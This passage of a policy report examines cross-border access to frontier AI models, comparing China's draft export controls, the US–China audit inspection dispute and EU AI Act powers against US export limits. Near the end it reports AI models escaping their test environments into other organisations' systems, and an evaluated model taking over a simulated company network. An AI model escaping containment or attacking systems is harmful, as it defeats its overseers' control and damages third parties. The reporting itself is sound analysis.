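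DeepSeek and MiniMax quickly registered to release models openly and license them abroad, according to a 22 October announcement by a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, reported in *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) on ChinaTechNews.com.

### What the draft would leave a foreign tester

A Chinese developer would apparently need no export licence to let the civil servant at AISI in London test a model above one of the thresholds, if she only sent it prompts through an API. This appears to be true even before the model's release, because the ministry made no distinction between released and unreleased models. The Chinese draft is more permissive on this point than the American letter of June 2026.

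She would need no licence to work on weights downloaded after an open release. To send her the weights before release, the developer would have to register under the current rules and obtain a licence under the draft. It might get the licence automatically by presenting the work as joint research, though the ministry's examples did not include safety testing. The developer could also put the model on its own cloud servers outside China and let her study its internals remotely. That deployment could qualify for an automatic licence, but the developer would need to check whether access to the internals counted as a further transfer.

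The developer would need a licence to share a description of the model's architecture or training methods, because such a description is core technology. If officials decided that the model was a prohibited hacking technology, the developer could not export its weights at all, even though testers would have the most reason to examine such a model.

Unpublished test results are not on the list of controlled technologies unless they reveal how the model works. But they are still data stored in China, so Article 36 could require approval to send them abroad if AISI counted as an enforcement body. The developer might therefore be free to let her question the model but not to send her its own report on the model. The American rules of June had the opposite result for Mythos 5.

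### China's reasons

The commerce ministry justified the draft on safety grounds. Its spokesperson said that terrorists or other malicious groups could use AI to write malicious code against infrastructure, defence industries or government systems, and that controls would help keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. American officials cited similar concerns when restricting Mythos. The government instead defends the April regulations as a way to protect Chinese sovereignty and companies. People's Daily Online's *China says EU's probe into Chinese company constitutes unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2026) reports that the justice ministry called the EU's subsidy rules a pretext for protectionism in the Nuctech case.

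The safety reasons fit only part of the draft. The Indian Express commentary *China's AI export order is a switch, not a wall* points out that the list also covers chip design and large computing clusters, which carry little risk of misuse, and that a top-ten ranking measures success, not danger. It concludes that Beijing wants leverage and a way to slow exports whenever it chooses. The previous revision of the list, in July 2025, supports this view. It added battery technologies, an addition that CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) took as a sign that China was confident it led the world in that field. Still, the ban on exporting malicious-code technology is a plausible safety measure, and a government interested only in leverage would have little reason to exempt open releases, which give the technology away permanently.

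### Enforcement and deterrence

No fine under Article 36 against a company for answering a foreign authority is widely known. Officials may rarely enforce the rule, companies may obey it, or officials may deal with breaches in private. When a company cites such a law as an excuse, foreign courts often ask how likely punishment is, and the lack of widely known fines makes the excuse less convincing.

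The security agencies have been more visible. In 2023 police raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American firm that investigates companies for clients, and detained five Chinese employees. Later that year state security officials raided Capvision, a consultancy that connects clients with industry experts. State television accused it of helping foreign clients, some linked to governments and intelligence agencies, obtain sensitive information. The Capvision case would give a Chinese engineer good reason to be cautious about an invitation from AISI.

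Some scholars of China think vague rules deter people more than clear ones. In a 2002 essay on censorship, the American scholar Perry Link compared the Chinese state to a giant snake coiled in a chandelier. It rarely moves, and the people below adjust their behaviour without being told what is forbidden. Link argued that a vague accusation frightens more people and makes each of them give up a wider range of activities. Developers face similar incentives when deciding whether to disclose technical information. A developer gains little from briefing a foreign tester, cannot be sure which laws apply, and risks its licences or its employees' freedom if it guesses wrong.

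The evidence from AI companies is mixed. DeepSeek answered Korean regulators in 2025 despite the data laws, which suggests the laws don't stop companies from responding when a market is at stake. But in October 2026 it registered under the new export rules within six days. DeepSeek may have answered the Korean regulators because they could restrict its app. Voluntary testers such as AISI have no such power, so fear of Chinese law is most likely to stop developers from sharing information with them.

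## The dispute over inspecting Chinese audit firms

For more than a decade, China barred accounting firms from opening their records to American inspectors. In 2022 it let the inspectors in. The dispute is better documented than any of the AI cases, and its outcome is known.

### What the inspectors wanted

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) is a non-profit body that Congress created in 2002, after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. It oversees the firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges. These firms check a company's accounts and sign an opinion on them. PCAOB inspectors later pick some of those audits and read the working papers, in which the auditors record their evidence and why they accepted it.

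An American who buys shares in a Chinese company in New York relies on an audit done in Shanghai or Beijing. US law therefore requires the auditor of any listed company, wherever it is based, to register with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) and accept inspection. The board inspects firms in more than 50 jurisdictions. Fifteen firms in mainland China and Hong Kong signed audits for 191 listed companies, together worth about $1.9 trillion, in the 13 months to September 2021 (PCAOB, 2021).

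The inspectors could not get the audit papers from the firms' American colleagues. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress* (2022) explains that the Chinese branches of networks such as PwC and KPMG audit most of the Chinese companies listed in the United States and are administratively separate from their parents. Both the papers and the people who could explain them were in China.

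### China's legal ground

In 2009 the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC), the country's stock market regulator, cited national security when it issued rules that kept auditors' working papers inside China unless officials agreed to their transfer. Chinese authorities also invoked the state secrets laws, according to the international law firm DLA Piper (2022). The worry had some basis, because auditors of a state oil company or a telecoms operator may see contracts, reserves or customer data that a government would want to protect.

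Article 177 of the Securities Law, in force since March 2020, put the restriction into statute. It bars foreign securities regulators from investigating or collecting evidence directly in China. It also bars any organisation or person from giving documents about securities business to anyone abroad without approval from the CSRC and other departments. The Data Security Law added a separate approval requirement in 2021.

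China denied that it was refusing to cooperate and said the PCAOB could see working papers under a cooperation agreement between the two governments. The two sides signed a memorandum in 2013 and began a pilot inspection in 2016, but the PCAOB decided early in the pilot that it was not getting enough access. Hogan Lovells' *New audit agreement reached by China and U.S* cites the CSRC as saying that it had handed over papers for 14 companies by April 2020. That is a small fraction of the Chinese companies listed in New York. In 2021 the PCAOB complained that Chinese officials persistently took positions that kept such agreements from being finished or fully carried out.

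### The case against the auditors

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, also needed the audit papers because it was investigating possible fraud at Chinese companies. The Chinese affiliates of the "Big Four" networks, Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PwC, refused its requests, saying that Chinese law forbade them to comply, although US law required them to.

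In 2012 the SEC brought a case against the firms before one of its own administrative judges. In January 2014 the judge ruled that they had wilfully refused to hand over the papers, in breach of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 law that also created the PCAOB. He had little sympathy for them, because they had built large businesses auditing US-listed companies while knowing they might one day have to refuse an American request. He barred them from practising before the SEC for six months. If the ban had taken effect, many Chinese companies would have had to find new auditors or miss their filing deadlines.

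The firms appealed, and in February 2015 they settled. The SEC (2015) censured the firms and collected $500,000 from each. The firms admitted that they had not produced the documents before the case began, and they had to follow set steps when the SEC asked for similar documents over the next four years. The SEC suspended the case for those four years on condition that they complied, according to WilmerHale's *SEC Settles Dispute with Chinese Accounting Firms*.

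The pressure had some effect, since the firms had by then started to provide the documents. But the settlement covered requests in the SEC's investigations, not the PCAOB's routine inspections. The SEC had also put pressure on accountants, who could not lift the Chinese restrictions. The CSRC could lift them, but a $500,000 fine on a Shanghai accounting firm gave it little reason to do so.

### Luckin Coffee and the 2020 Act

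The Chinese chain Luckin Coffee listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange in 2019. In April 2020 it disclosed that its chief operating officer and some of his staff had apparently invented about 2.2 billion yuan ($310 million) of sales. The share price fell by about three-quarters in a day, and Nasdaq removed the company that summer.

The PCAOB had never been able to inspect Luckin's auditor, Ernst & Young's Chinese affiliate, properly, and many in Congress linked this to the fraud. That link is weakened by the fact that the auditor itself found the false transactions while checking the 2019 accounts. Two senators had introduced a bill on foreign auditors a year before the scandal, but the scandal gave it momentum, and the Senate passed it without opposition seven weeks after Luckin's disclosure.

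The bill became law in December 2020 as the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act. Each year, the PCAOB decides whether a foreign government's position prevents it from fully inspecting audit firms in that country. If it does, the SEC identifies the listed companies that use those firms. If a company is identified three years in a row, the SEC must ban trading in its shares.

The PCAOB made its first finding against mainland China and Hong Kong in December 2021, so the ban would have begun in 2024. By late September 2022 the SEC had put 163 Chinese companies on its list. The Senate had passed a bill to cut the three years to two, which would have brought the ban forward to 2023.

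Under the Act, unlike in the 2012 case, Chinese companies would lose their place on the American market if their auditors refused to cooperate. Some were state-owned, and others were among China's best-known businesses. The Chinese government, which alone could let the inspectors in, now had a strong reason to do so.

### The Statement of Protocol

The PCAOB signed a Statement of Protocol with the CSRC and China's finance ministry on 26 August 2022. The SEC has not published the text, reportedly because China asked it not to. Each side described the agreement in its own words, and the descriptions differ:

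| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of audits | The PCAOB chooses alone, with no Chinese input | The two sides discuss the plan in advance |
| Working papers | Inspectors see complete papers with nothing blacked out, and keep what they need | Chinese regulators obtain the papers and pass them on |
| Interviews | The PCAOB has direct access to everyone who worked on an audit | Chinese officials take part and assist |
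| Sensitive data | Inspectors read it under a "view only" procedure | Special procedures apply, and Chinese data laws govern transfers |

To check that the agreement worked in practice, the PCAOB sent more than 30 staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks that autumn, according to its *FACT SHEET* (2022). They inspected eight audits, four at KPMG Huazhen, KPMG's mainland firm, and four at PwC in Hong Kong. They chose from the kinds of audit that China had previously put off limits, including those of large state-owned enterprises. They started with five audits and added three as the firms told them more about their work. To test whether China would keep to the agreement, they asked for two large transfers of documents, one halfway through and one at the end, and the Chinese authorities met both deadlines.

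On 15 December 2022 the PCAOB announced that it had obtained complete access for the first time and withdrew its finding against China, which reset the three-year count to zero. Later that month Congress shortened the count to two years, so the next finding against China would lead to a ban sooner.

The American and Chinese accounts conflicted less in practice than on paper. According to the fact sheet, the CSRC arranged for witnesses to appear and Chinese authorities transferred the documents. The PCAOB got what it wanted to see, and China kept its rule that nothing goes directly from a Chinese firm to a foreign regulator. Even after the deal, Hogan Lovells advised accounting firms in China not to answer the PCAOB without involving the CSRC or the finance ministry.

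China also reduced how much there was to inspect. In August 2022 the CSRC said that working papers do not generally contain state secrets, although China had for years cited secrecy as a reason to withhold them. But the CSRC also stressed that listed companies must protect secret information when they deal with their accountants, and Hogan Lovells points out that some restricted data may therefore never reach an auditor's files. Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and Sinopec, had announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. Their departure meant that China would not have to open their audits to inspection every year, though the PCAOB still inspected audits of other state enterprises that autumn.

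### What the inspectors found

The PCAOB published the first results in May 2023. It found serious deficiencies in all four audits it reviewed at KPMG Huazhen and in three of the four at PwC Hong Kong. A deficiency of this kind means the auditor did not gather enough evidence to support its opinion, though the company's accounts may still be correct.

The deficiency rate of seven in eight audits is well above the 40% that the PCAOB found across all the firms it inspected in that cycle, and the 26% for the Big Four, according to Thomson Reuters' *audit deficiency rate drops in 2024 in sign of improvement*. The comparison is rough because the inspectors picked risky audits and reviewed only four at KPMG Huazhen, which was the main auditor of 30 listed companies and helped with the audits of 77 more. The PCAOB's own report on the firm warns that results are not necessarily comparable among firms.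 Erica Williams, then the board's chair, told reporters that such high rates were "not unexpected" in places inspected for the first time, CFO Dive reported. Even so, the inspectors found problems that they had been unable to see during the years when they were refused access. In November 2023 the PCAOB fined PwC's mainland and Hong Kong firms $7 million in total because their staff had shared answers to internal training tests.

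Gary Gensler, then chair of the SEC, wrote in its *Statement on PCAOB’s Determinations Regarding Public Accounting Firms in China* (2022) that the December finding addressed only the PCAOB's access, not the quality of the audits.

### The position in 2025 and 2026

The agreement has lasted, though American officials keep questioning it. The PCAOB's undated *Board Determinations Under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act*, still online at the end of 2025, lists no finding in effect against any country. In February 2026 the SEC's new chair, Paul Atkins, told the Senate Banking Committee that the PCAOB's new members would look at whether inspectors really had "robust access" in China. *US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance* (Roland, 2026) describes this as a response to suspicions that China might be gaming the deal.

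The PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in mainland China that October, the first visit there by a head of the board. He watched inspectors at work in Shanghai and met the head of the CSRC and a vice-minister of finance in Beijing, according to China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026). In 2022 China had required the inspectors to work from Hong Kong, so the Shanghai inspections modestly extend their access. Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) reports that the American side insisted it had not lowered its standards in China and that the cooperation depended on continued full access.

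### Why China agreed

The threat of losing the American market was the main reason China agreed to the 2022 protocol. An earlier memorandum and pilot programme between the PCAOB and the CSRC had not led to regular inspections, and the main change between the failed pilot and the protocol was the deadline. The timing within 2022 also fits, because the CSRC began passing on documents for PCAOB investigations in April, before it signed the protocol. The PCAOB also credits the Act, as might be expected of a body that Congress created, but the record supports its view.

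The threat was credible partly because officials had little discretion to drop it. The SEC must ban trading after the set number of years without inspection, and the PCAOB must reassess the facts at least once a year. The United States could also afford to carry out the threat. American investors would have lost money on Chinese shares, but the Congressional Research Service estimated that these made up only about 2.5% of the American market. China could stop the process at any time by letting the inspectors in.

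The requirements for compliance were clear, which a threat alone would not have achieved. Auditing standards already set out what auditors must record, so both sides knew which papers were in dispute. The PCAOB had also defined "complete access" as three conditions that it could check: it must choose the audits, see full papers and question the staff. China could meet those conditions without giving up its claim that foreign officials need its consent, since everything still went through the CSRC. The "view only" procedure covered the most sensitive material, such as personal data, so neither side had a reason to hold up the rest.

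### How far the comparison with AI goes

An AI developer whose home government objects to foreign testing is in a similar position to KPMG Huazhen. It cannot lift the restriction itself, and punishing it may achieve little unless the punishment also harms its government's interests. The PCAOB's insistence on choosing which audits to inspect is also relevant to AI testing. If the US or Chinese government decided which models a foreign tester could examine, the tester would learn little about the models left out.

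The comparison works best for documents. A developer's unpublished test results and incident records resemble an auditor's working papers, since regulators read both to judge whether someone did a job properly. But AI lacks the standards that made the Chinese dispute manageable. An experienced auditor knows what a complete file contains, whereas each AI developer decides much of what to record about its tests, and a regulator may not know which document to ask for.

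"View only" rules protect an audit file because the inspector cannot take it away, but they protect an AI model much less, because a single answer from the model can be dangerous. An inspector who reads about a coffee chain's invented sales learns something embarrassing and perhaps commercially valuable, but nothing that would help anyone attack a power station. A tester who questions a model with its safeguards removed may receive information that would help with such an attack.

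Most foreign authorities also have nothing like the American stock market to bargain with. In 2022 that market was worth $52.2 trillion, 2.6 times as much as the Chinese and Hong Kong markets together. The EU has some leverage because it can restrict the sale of a model, but Britain's AISI cannot even demand to see one. Britain also depends on American models more than American developers depend on British customers. A British threat to ban Fable 5 would have been hard to believe, since Downing Street asked for an exemption when the June 2026 export order cut British users off from the model.

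In its dispute with China, the United States argued that companies wanting access to American markets must accept American inspectors. The SEC's *PCAOB Agreement with China on Audit Inspections and Investigations* says investor protection should not depend on where a company is located. European officials could say the same about AI safety, and Washington would have trouble objecting to the principle. It could still answer that AI, unlike an audit file, can be used as a weapon.

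Delay also harmed the PCAOB's work less than it would harm AI testing. Working papers describe a finished audit, and inspectors can learn nearly as much from them a year later. The PCAOB could therefore still find the deficiencies it was looking for after 13 years of refusals and negotiations, counted from the 2009 rules. A tester who wants to find a dangerous ability before customers can use it may have only a few weeks, and the developer may have replaced the model by the time two governments agree on a procedure.

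## When a foreign law demands what the home government forbids

In the audit dispute, American law required Chinese accounting firms to produce papers that Chinese law barred them from sending abroad. American AI developers could face the same problem in Europe. In June 2026, the US government cut off foreign access to two models with one letter. Seven weeks later, the European Commission gained the power to demand access to models and to fine developers that refuse.

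### What the Commission can demand

Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can ask any developer with a general-purpose model on the EU market for the documents the Act requires it to keep, and for any other information needed to judge whether the developer is complying. For the most capable models, the documents include test results and accounts of attempts to break the safeguards. Each request must state its purpose and set a deadline. The developer "shall supply" the information, and the article makes no exception for developers whose home governments object.

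If the documents are not enough, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself, after consulting a board of member state representatives. The Commission's Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, adopted in July, lets the Commission ask for access including source code, weights, the servers that host the model, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also tell the developer to switch off any logging that would record what the testers did. American officials may want that logging kept on. The White House framework of August 2026 has developers log who uses a model during the government's early access, and an export licence could carry a similar condition.

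Article 93 allows the Commission to ask a developer to take safety measures or to restrict, withdraw or recall its model. Under the July regulation, the Commission can also keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and prima facie evidence of a breach.

Fines under Article 101 can reach 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fixed sum is higher for developers with a turnover below €500 million, so a developer with a turnover of €100 million risks a fine of 15% of it. The Commission can fine a developer for withholding documents, giving misleading answers, denying access to a model or ignoring a request under Article 93. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

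Article 78 of the EU AI Act obliges the European Commission and everyone who works for it to protect trade secrets, source code, national security interests and classified information. The Commission says developers send their documents through a secure platform called EU SEND. Outside experts must promise confidentiality and show that they have adequate security.

These duties would help a developer apply for an American export licence, but they don't remove the need for one. They govern what the Commission does with material it already holds, whereas an unlicensed export breaks American law when the material leaves the United States. Article 78 also protects information classified under "Union or national law", but "national law" here most naturally means the law of a member state rather than American law. The article lets the Commission share confidential information with regulators outside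 the EU that have signed confidentiality agreements with the Commission, so an American licensing officer would want to know who else might see the material.

A developer that keeps a model from AISI at Washington's request breaks no British law, but one that refuses the Commission access could now be fined. Voluntary testing still has a large advantage, because AISI tests many models before release, while the EU AI Act's duties mainly concern models that a developer puts on the EU market. A developer that keeps a model out of Europe, as Anthropic did with Mythos in April 2026, could argue that the Commission has no right to inspect it.

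### The first requests

The AI Office first used Article 91 on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents developers that have to deal with the Office. A legal briefing on Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but that is too late, because by 26 August a Commission spokesman had told reporters that the requests had gone to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*).

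The Commission did not name the companies at first. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, later said that about ten developers of the most advanced models had received questions about safety and about 20 companies had received questions about copyright and training data, according to the Polish broadcaster TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. She confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and companies from China were among them.

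The safety questions covered how developers protect their models against intruders, insiders and other AI systems, how they monitor models after release, and how they use outside experts to test them. Virkkunen considers outside testing of very capable models a duty under the Act. The Commission enclosed guidance on such testing because it takes skill and time.

The letters were titled "Simple request for information", which could mislead a recipient. According to Mondaq, the Act's rules for certain AI systems allow a company to leave a simple request unanswered. Article 91, which covers models, does not distinguish simple requests from binding ones, and dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) describes the requests to the Chinese companies as binding.

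By November companies had replied, and the AI Office was analysing the answers. Virkkunen did not say whether the Chinese companies had replied. They may have needed their government's approval to reply, under China's data law restricting disclosures to foreign enforcement bodies.

The Commission then turned to that summer's incidents, in which OpenAI and Anthropic models broke out of their test environments and into other organisations' systems. The Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. On 6 November it sent both companies more questions about how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which cases had affected Europe. Virkkunen admitted that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas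 volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), a Portuguese report. She added that the developers did not always know what their own agents were doing.

On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. Its unnamed sources dated the questions about incidents to October. Virkkunen's date is more reliable because she gave it on the record three days after the event, though there may have been earlier contact. The Commission's spokesperson would say only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

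No public account of these exchanges includes an American objection or a developer citing American law as its reason for not answering. The clearest legal dispute so far is over the AI Act itself. Lawyers disagree about whether it covers the models' escapes, because it exempts research and testing that a developer does before putting a model on the market, and the escapes happened during internal tests. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could treat the escapes as a failure to assess risks properly.

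A conflict is more likely if the Commission moves from asking developers about their models to examining the models itself. It has been building its own secure test environments and has discussed them with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), a German report. A developer that had to install a copy of its weights there would clearly be exporting them.

### Redactions for national security

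The EU's code of practice already allows some foreign secrecy. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter (2025) promise to give the AI Office a "Model Report" by the time they release a model, explaining which dangers they tested for and why they consider the remaining risk acceptable. They must not redact the AI Office's copy, except where a national security law that applies to them requires it.

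The EU accepts that another country's law can determine which parts of a safety report its AI Office reads. The redacted parts may be the most useful. A developer that learned the results of the US government's classified hacking tests would have to redact them, so the AI Office could read about other dangers but not the one that most worried the US government. Chinese secrecy law is broader, so a Chinese signatory could justify redacting even more.

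The exception covers only redactions that a law *requires*, so a developer that removed a passage merely because a White House official asked would break its promise under the code. An export order would be a better justification, but only if it covered information about the model, which the June letter did not. The clause's weakness is that the AI Office cannot see the redacted text, and the code gives it no procedure for checking the developer's reading of its own country's law.

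The code is also voluntary and cannot amend the Act. The AI Office could still request the missing passages under Article 91, which has no national security exception. It would be awkward for the Commission to fine a developer for a redaction that its own code permits, and Article 101 requires it to take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. Developers that have not signed the code could not rely on either point. In *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*, the law firm Paul, Weiss also expects them to face more requests for information and access than signatories.

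### A worked example

Suppose an American developer has a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, including €3 billion from the EU. Its newest model accounts for €1.2 billion of the European sales. The Commerce Department has imposed a licence requirement on the model and, unlike in June, on technical information about it, and has then licensed ordinary use by European customers. The model is on sale in Europe, but the developer still needs permission to send anyone there a description of how it works or what it can be made to do.

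The AI Office asks for every evaluation report on the model within 20 working days. The reports total 400 pages. The developer's lawyers think the home government's order does not cover 360 of those pages, which contain scores and general descriptions of the tests. The other 40 contain working attack code and the prompts that produced it.

| The developer's choice | Risk in the EU | Risk in the US |
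|---|---|---|
| Apply for a licence and wait | None if the Commission extends the deadline; otherwise a fine of up to €600 million | None |
| Send 360 pages and black out 40 | A fine for incomplete information, up to €600 million | None, if the redactions catch everything |
| Refuse the whole request | A fine of up to €600 million, then perhaps an evaluation or an order to withdraw the model | None |
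| Send all 400 pages without a licence | None | A civil penalty of about $375,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction; for wilful violations, a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison |
| Withdraw the model from the EU | €1.2 billion in lost sales a year, and still a possible fine for the earlier refusal | None |

The obvious first step is to apply for a licence, but American agencies have up to 90 days to decide an application, while the developer has only about 28 days to reply to the Commission. The July regulation allows the Commission to extend a deadline if the developer gives good reasons and the delay won't harm the investigation. A pending licence application is a good reason for at least one extension.

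If Commerce refuses the licence or does not answer in time, the developer's best choice is to redact the restricted material and send everything else. The €600 million is a maximum, and the Commission must keep any fine proportionate. A developer that sent nine-tenths of the material on time, and explained which law barred it from sending the rest, would probably pay far less, if anything.

Refusing to send anything is much harder to defend. American law does not stop the developer from sending the 360 pages, so withholding them is its own choice, and the Commission could point this out when setting the fine.

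The European financial penalties are far larger than the American ones. Even if each of ten reports counted as a separate violation, the basic American civil penalties would total under $4 million. The developer would still be unlikely to send the 40 pages, because its executives could go to prison and Commerce could take away its right to export anything. The €600 million fine equals six months of the model's European sales, so a single fine, even at the maximum, would not make leaving worthwhile. The Commission would need to fine the developer repeatedly or order the model off the market. If the developer did leave, the Commission would have five years to fine it for the original refusal.

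If Commerce had banned all foreign use, as it did in June, the developer would have had no European sales of the model to lose, so a threat to withdraw the model from the market would have had no force.

### How courts weigh the two laws

American judges have dealt with this conflict for decades, usually in reverse, when an American court demands documents that a foreign law forbids a company to send. The leading case is the Supreme Court's 1987 decision in *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale v. US District Court*.

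In 1980 a French-built light aircraft crashed in Iowa and injured two people, who sued the two manufacturers, both owned by the French state. The manufacturers argued that the plaintiffs had to use the Hague Evidence Convention to get documents from France, and that the French blocking law made it a crime to send them any other way. The US Supreme Court held that the Convention was optional and did not replace ordinary American procedure, and that a foreign blocking law does not take away an American court's power to order a party to produce evidence. By five votes to four, it also declined to make litigants try the Convention first.

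The Court still told judges to respect foreign interests, and to do so case by case. It pointed to five considerations:

- how important the documents are to the case
- how specific the request is
- whether the information originated in the United States
- whether there is another way to get it
- how far refusing would harm important American interests, and how far complying would harm those of the country where the information is

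Some courts add the hardship that the company would face and whether it has acted in good faith.

A European judge who applied the same test to the developer in the example would easily decide in favor of disclosing the 360 pages. They matter to the investigation, the request is specific, and letting the AI Office read a table of scores would harm no important American interest. The attack code would be harder to decide. It originated in the United States, the AI Office can learn a good deal about the developer's testing without it, and Washington has a serious interest in keeping it from spreading. But the request is specific, and the Office may have no other way to confirm that the developer summarized its worst results honestly.

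There are reasons to doubt that the Commission would reason like this. A judge in a civil case has no stake in who wins, but the Commission decides what to ask for, whether the answer is good enough and how much to fine. The July regulation has 15 articles on procedure and none on conflicts with foreign law. The Commission must act proportionately, and a developer could raise the conflict on that ground, but a judge would probably hear the argument only when the developer appealed a fine to the Court of Justice.

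Judges in Europe and the United States have so far been unreceptive to the argument that a company's home law forbids it to comply with a foreign regulator. In 2024 the Chinese company Nuctech asked the EU's General Court to suspend a Commission demand for employees' emails stored in China, saying that Chinese law forbade it to hand them over, but the court's president refused. In 2014 an SEC administrative law judge also rejected this argument from the Chinese affiliates of the Big Four accounting firms.

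American judges have often ordered companies to ignore the French law because France almost never enforces it. The United States does enforce its export controls, so a European court would have to take them seriously. In *Société Internationale v. Rogers* (1958), the US Supreme Court considered a Swiss company that had failed to produce bank records because Swiss law and the Swiss authorities prevented it. The Court accepted that a judge could order production, but it would not let the company lose its whole case over a failure it had tried in good faith to avoid. By the same logic, the Commission could insist that its request was valid but impose only a small fine, or none, on a developer that had applied for a licence and been refused.

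National security arguments are the hardest to carry over from American courts to European ones. American judges tend to defer to their government when it says that a disclosure would endanger the country. EU judges in Luxembourg don't owe it that deference, and the American government would be reluctant to show them the classified evidence that might persuade them.

### American measures against foreign rules

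Besides controlling exports, the US government has opposed foreign regulation of American technology. The measures below change what might happen if the AI Office punishes a developer, but none of them prohibits developers from answering it.

On 21 February 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum on what he called overseas extortion of American companies. He told officials to consider tariffs and other responses to foreign digital taxes, fines and regulations, and to set up a way for companies to report them. A White House fact sheet singled out two EU laws, the Digital Markets Act on competition and the Digital Services Act on online content. The memorandum gives orders only to American officials and does not stop companies from complying with foreign laws. It puts pressure on foreign governments instead. For example, if the European Commission fined an American developer, the United States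 might respond with tariffs on European cars.

That June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, gave CAISI its current mission, which includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". CAISI cannot stop a developer from talking to EU regulators. But it is the government body that knows most about developers' models, so a developer might consult it about a difficult European request. Its mandate gives it a reason to advise against disclosing more than the law requires.

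The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, went furthest towards restricting companies themselves. In August 2025 its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, wrote to 13 technology companies, including Apple, Meta, Microsoft and Google's parent, Alphabet. He warned that they might break American law if they censored Americans to satisfy European or British rules, or weakened their encryption at a foreign government's request. He argued that a company deceives its customers if it promises them secure messages and then quietly weakens that security.

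The letters do not cover test results or access to models, and they did not go to OpenAI or Anthropic. Ferguson's reasoning could still apply to AI developers. If the AI Office asked for users' conversations, a developer that had promised Americans privacy would have to leave out Americans' conversations. And if the Commission used Article 93 to make a chatbot refuse certain topics, and the developer applied the change worldwide, the FTC might call that censorship of Americans.

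Only one proposal would make compliance itself illegal. In March 2025 Senator Bill Hagerty, a Republican, introduced a bill against the EU's corporate sustainability due diligence directive, which requires large companies to look for human rights abuses and environmental damage in their supply chains. The bill would bar companies it defines as important to the national interest, including many federal contractors, from complying with the directive or similar foreign rules. Violators could face a $1 million fine and lose federal contracts for up to three years. The bill has not become law and does not concern AI, but it closely resembles the French and Chinese blocking statutes, and Congress could write a similar one for the AI Act.

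Such a law has a precedent. Since 1977 the United States has forbidden American companies to cooperate with the Arab League's boycott of Israel. A company may not tell a boycotting country whether it does business with Israel, and it must report many boycott-related requests to the Commerce Department. A similar duty to report requests from the AI Office would let Washington intervene before a developer replied.

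The EU has responded mainly by insisting on its right to make its own rules. In August 2025, when Trump threatened tariffs and chip export restrictions against countries with digital taxes and regulations, a Commission spokesperson replied that regulating economic activity on EU territory was a sovereign right. The EU also has an anti-coercion law, in force since 2023, that allows it to retaliate against a country that uses trade to try to change EU policies.

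The EU has been more flexible about the due diligence directive. In a joint trade statement in August 2025, it promised Washington that the directive would not unduly restrict transatlantic trade, and that December EU negotiators agreed to apply it only to much larger companies. European businesses had also lobbied for this change, so American pressure was not the only cause.

The Commission has not made a comparable concession on its powers over AI models, which took effect on schedule in August 2026. A few weeks earlier, it had fined Google a total of €890 million under the Digital Markets Act. AP reported that the AI Office was taking on 38 more people to monitor developers. The Commission has not yet fined a developer under the AI Act's rules for models, and Bloomberg expects that even opening proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could raise tensions with Washington.

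## The security reasons for limits

American officials have defended their limits on foreign access mainly as security measures, and Chinese officials gave similar reasons for their draft export controls in October 2026. A foreign judge or minister who has to decide how much respect such a limit deserves needs to know how good those reasons are. Neither government has published a full case. Put together from what American officials have said, and strengthened where they left gaps, it runs:

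1. Early access to a frontier model gives whoever holds it a real ability to attack computer systems.
2. Every outside body with access is one more place from which the model or its secrets can leak.
3. The home government needs time to repair its own systems before others get the model.
4. A delay costs allies little.
5. A limit keeps the ability out of adversaries' hands.

If all five are true, a home government is right to make foreign testers wait, and perhaps to keep some material from them permanently. Officials can also argue that even a modest risk of a leak may justify a temporary delay, because nobody can recall a leaked model.

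The security reasons for limits do not all support the same policy. Making foreign testers wait a month does little to prevent leaks, because they can still leak the model once they have it. If the home government needs time for repairs, a delay makes sense even when the testers are trustworthy, but that need alone does not justify a ban.

### Can the models really attack?

There is good evidence that AI models can hack into computer systems. In spring 2026 AISI tested Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic had withheld from the public. According to a summary of AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), it solved 73% of expert-level "capture the flag" tasks, which involve breaking into a system to retrieve hidden data. No model had completed tasks that difficult before April 2025. AISI also had it attack a simulated company network. The attack had 32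 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview took over the whole network in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

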